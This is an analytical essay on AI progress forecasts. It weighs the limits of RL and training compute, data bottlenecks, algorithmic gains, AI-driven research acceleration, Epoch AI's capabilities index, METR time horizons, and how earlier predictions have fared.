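He thought developers could still raise RL compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and then tenfold again, because OpenAI had already shown with GPT-4.5 that it could afford a run of that size. He therefore predicted only a little slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's first update of 2026, similarly predicted that the horizon would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending.

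### Limits on total training compute

Fourfold annual growth may not last either. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors could in theory pay for several more tenfold increases, but that uncertain returns will make them cautious. They will tend to fund one increase, see how well the resulting products sell, then decide about the next. Larger projects also take longer, so each increase takes more time than the last.

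*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Slowing fourfold yearly growth by that much leaves growth of about 1.4- to 1.6-fold a year and a yearly gain of only 0.15b to 0.2b. The post also expects natural text for pretraining to run out at around the same time. The predicted slowdown in compute depends on the market as much as on the training curves, and would come later if revenue justified ever larger data centers.

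### Could data or research become the bottleneck?

Data may be scarcer than compute. A July 2026 Transformer article, *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, presents the case that data will hold back even AI systems that do their own research. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, points out that AI research requires skills such as designing experiments and running enormous computer clusters. Much of the knowledge needed for this work exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run.

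Reed imagines that every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera and narrates their work. He expects that developers would need months of recordings before they could start training, and that the first attempt would fail. Delays like these could add several years to a process that some forecasters expect to take months.

Companies that build environments for reinforcement learning face the same problem on a smaller scale. Peter McIntyre runs one of them, Trajectory Labs, which supplies several leading developers. To train models to resist prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document), his company needs people who are very good at such attacks, and the supply of them is limited. He warns that a developer who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

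Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks money and better learning methods will solve this. Developers already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, though that is far less than the tens of billions they spend on compute. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than self-driving cars have needed, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. Davidson expects AI researchers to find a more efficient method quickly, and a model that used it would need little human data in each new field.

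The two sides disagree mainly about whether a method that works in digital environments will also work where data are scarce and results take months to arrive. Davidson's argument depends on automated researchers inventing new paradigms, which Reed doubts they will be good at. The human example shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how soon anyone will achieve it in AI.

Naam, writing in September 2026, argues that returns diminish throughout AI research. AI already helps improve AI, but the process can sustain itself only if each improvement speeds up research enough to produce the next one. Naam estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest. He still expects extremely fast progress by the standards of other technologies, and superhuman performance in fields such as formal mathematics, where a program can check every answer.

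In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues from his experience of training models that agents are good at improving a single number, such as the loss on a test set, but a developer has to make many improvements work together. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of good post-training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities.

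Lambert expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. This prediction is hard to test unless he specifies the measure, because the same progress can be linear on Epoch AI's index and exponential in METR's task lengths.

### Better algorithms and falling prices

An algorithm that needs a third of the compute for the same result has the same effect as tripling the compute. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* uses this to argue that progress will continue even if investment stops growing relative to the economy. It assumes that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3 a year and better hardware by about 1.4, for a combined factor of 4.2 a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years.

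If compute grows fourfold in a year and algorithms contribute another factor of 3, the yearly gain is 1.1b instead of the 0.6b from compute alone. The same factor from algorithms would have raised the yearly gain during the rapid growth of RL compute from 3b to 3.5b, so progress would slow to about a third of its earlier rate instead of a fifth.

The factor of 3 for algorithms is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the price of the same performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Dividing by the factor of 1.4 for hardware leaves about 3.6 to 7. But some of that comes from training small models to imitate large ones, which doesn't improve the best model. If the factor is between 3 and 7, algorithms add between 0.5b and 0.85b points a year.

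A yearly average also hides sudden jumps. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's advantage over GPT-4o to a major algorithmic innovation rather than a large increase in training compute. An estimate that includes this jump already counts part of the benefit of reinforcement learning as algorithmic progress, so adding the gains from RL compute would count some of that benefit twice.

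Falling prices can help with training as well as use, because reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts. When a model becomes cheaper to run, a developer can generate more attempts for the same money. More pretraining could also offset some of the slowdown by increasing b, as it did in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, though the extra pretraining takes compute from the same budget.

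### AI that speeds up AI research

AI could also speed up the research that produces better algorithms. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October, looked at internal data and interviewed researchers.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. It was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it called this figure very uncertain. It saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that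 conclusion.

If AI doubled the yearly gain from compute and algorithms, that gain would rise from 1.1b to 2.2b. This would offset much of the slowdown but fall short of the earlier 3.5b.

There are good reasons to treat the doubling with caution. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may therefore overstate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found only a 1.4-fold acceleration when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave this estimate very little weight.

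Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates that agents at the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

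The Russian technology site iXBT also reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's agents succeeded in only 29% of tasks that involved creating environments for training and evaluation. McIntyre describes this work as short of experts, so the agents were not yet close to removing that bottleneck on their own.

### The capabilities index through 2026

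Progress on Epoch AI's index showed no sign of slowing up to the middle of 2026. The best score rose from 142.7 (o1, December 2024) to 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025), a rate of 12.6 points a year, and then to 162.5 (Claude Fable 5, June 2026), a rate of 15 points a year. No model released between then and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, but gaps of two or three months are normal. For example, the best score rose by only 0.3 points in the two months after GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

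These figures come from data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. iXBT reports that OpenAI, using its own version of the index, put progress at 16.4 points a year between August 2025 and its November update.

A slowdown that began in June 2026 would be detectable by the start of 2027 only if it had cut the rate of progress by about half or more. Epoch AI extended its trend to the start of 2027 and predicts a best score of about 170 by then. Its 90% prediction interval, which allows for uncertainty in the trend and the scatter of individual models, runs from 166 to 176. If progress had become five times slower in June, the best score would be about 163.5, clearly below the interval. If the rate had only halved, the score would be about 165.9, just outside it. A slowdown that began in the autumn would be too recent to detect.

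The faster trend may also have started more recently than it appears. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year, but this trend line ends in February 2025, and Epoch AI treats every later model as a reasoning model. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1. Either the date is imprecise or something besides reasoning models contributed.

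### METR's time horizons and their limits

METR's time horizons point in the same direction. The last column of the table is calculated from the doubling times.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Recent models, as of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

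The first three rows come from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The last comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a secondhand account of METR's update of 20 November 2026. Faisal reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week. METR changed its set of tasks in between, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

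The measurements have also become much less precise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower end, a difference of over a year of progress at one doubling every four months. The task set contained few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone.

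The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to the second half of its title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The models did much worse where success depended on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models designed new evaluations for METR, but its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

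A long horizon on METR's tasks therefore doesn't mean a model can do a week of ordinary work unaided. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the benchmark with internal data from two companies in November 2026. For an 80% success rate, he found a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools) and about 9 minutes at Google. The horizons he extrapolated from the capabilities index were 33 and 41 times longer.

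Some of this gap arises because METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist who knows the code can be up to 10 times as fast. That difference is too small to explain the whole gap of 30 to 40 times. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from the benchmark predicted.

OpenAI's success rates on tasks of several hours still rose by a factor of roughly two or more between March and October, so progress on real work has not stalled. This comparison is uncertain, because researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved.

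### How have earlier forecasts done?

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that progress would be very fast in 2025 as developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, for example reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. Progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate, and the larger training runs produced no very large jumps.

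Cotra made the opposite mistake. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative.

| Forecast | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt: possibly an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 | Too fast |
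| Epoch AI (2025): RL compute may catch up with total training compute within a year, and progress may then slow | xAI reported reinforcement learning at pretraining scale in July 2025, but overall progress did not slow |
| Cotra: a horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026 | Probably too slow, as recent models reached about a working week |
| *METR Time Horizons*: slower growth in 2026 or 2027 | Not in 2026 |
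| Ord: appreciable slowing from 2027 | Too early to judge |

Researchers who follow the subject closely also failed to anticipate the acceleration at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

These errors don't show that the next forecast of slowing will fail. Epoch AI was right that RL compute could catch up quickly, at least at one company, and it never claimed that overall progress had to slow as a result. Ord's prediction is about future years. The record of past forecasts is a better reason for wide error margins than for confidence in either side.

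### Why overall progress can't isolate reinforcement learning

The capabilities index measures finished models, which developers improve in several ways at once. In the invented example below, the index rises by 14 points a year whether or not reinforcement learning is becoming less effective.

| Source of improvement | First year | Second year, steady returns to RL | Second year, falling returns to RL |
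|---|---|---|---|
| More RL compute | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Better pretraining | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Better algorithms and data | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Longer reasoning | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Someone who saw only the totals could not tell the last two columns apart. Higher spending on answers is especially easy to overlook because a test that ignores cost scores a model the same even if it needs ten times as many tokens. Ord himself expected METR's horizons to keep rising partly for this reason.

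METR's finding about Anthropic doesn't separate these causes either, because the company's total training compute may have grown no faster than before while a larger share went to reinforcement learning. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

Comparing models with and without reasoning training gives at best a crude estimate. Reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6, so one could credit the remaining 8 points to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. If that contribution fell to a fifth of its size, total progress would slow to 7.6 points a year and time horizons would double about every eight months. This is close to the growth that *METR Time Horizons* reports for before 2024, which was roughly threefold a year. But the calculation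 assumes that everything else would have kept adding 6 points a year, and nobody can check this because all the leading models now use reasoning training.

To measure the returns to reinforcement learning, outsiders would need to know at least how much RL compute each model used and how good its pretrained version was. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI recently released some information about pretraining quality by publishing how its pretraining perplexity has improved over time. It also asked other companies to do the same and proposed using this measure to track the pace of progress. If companies also published each model's RL compute, researchers could compare models with similar pretraining and see how much each further tenfold increase in RL compute had added.
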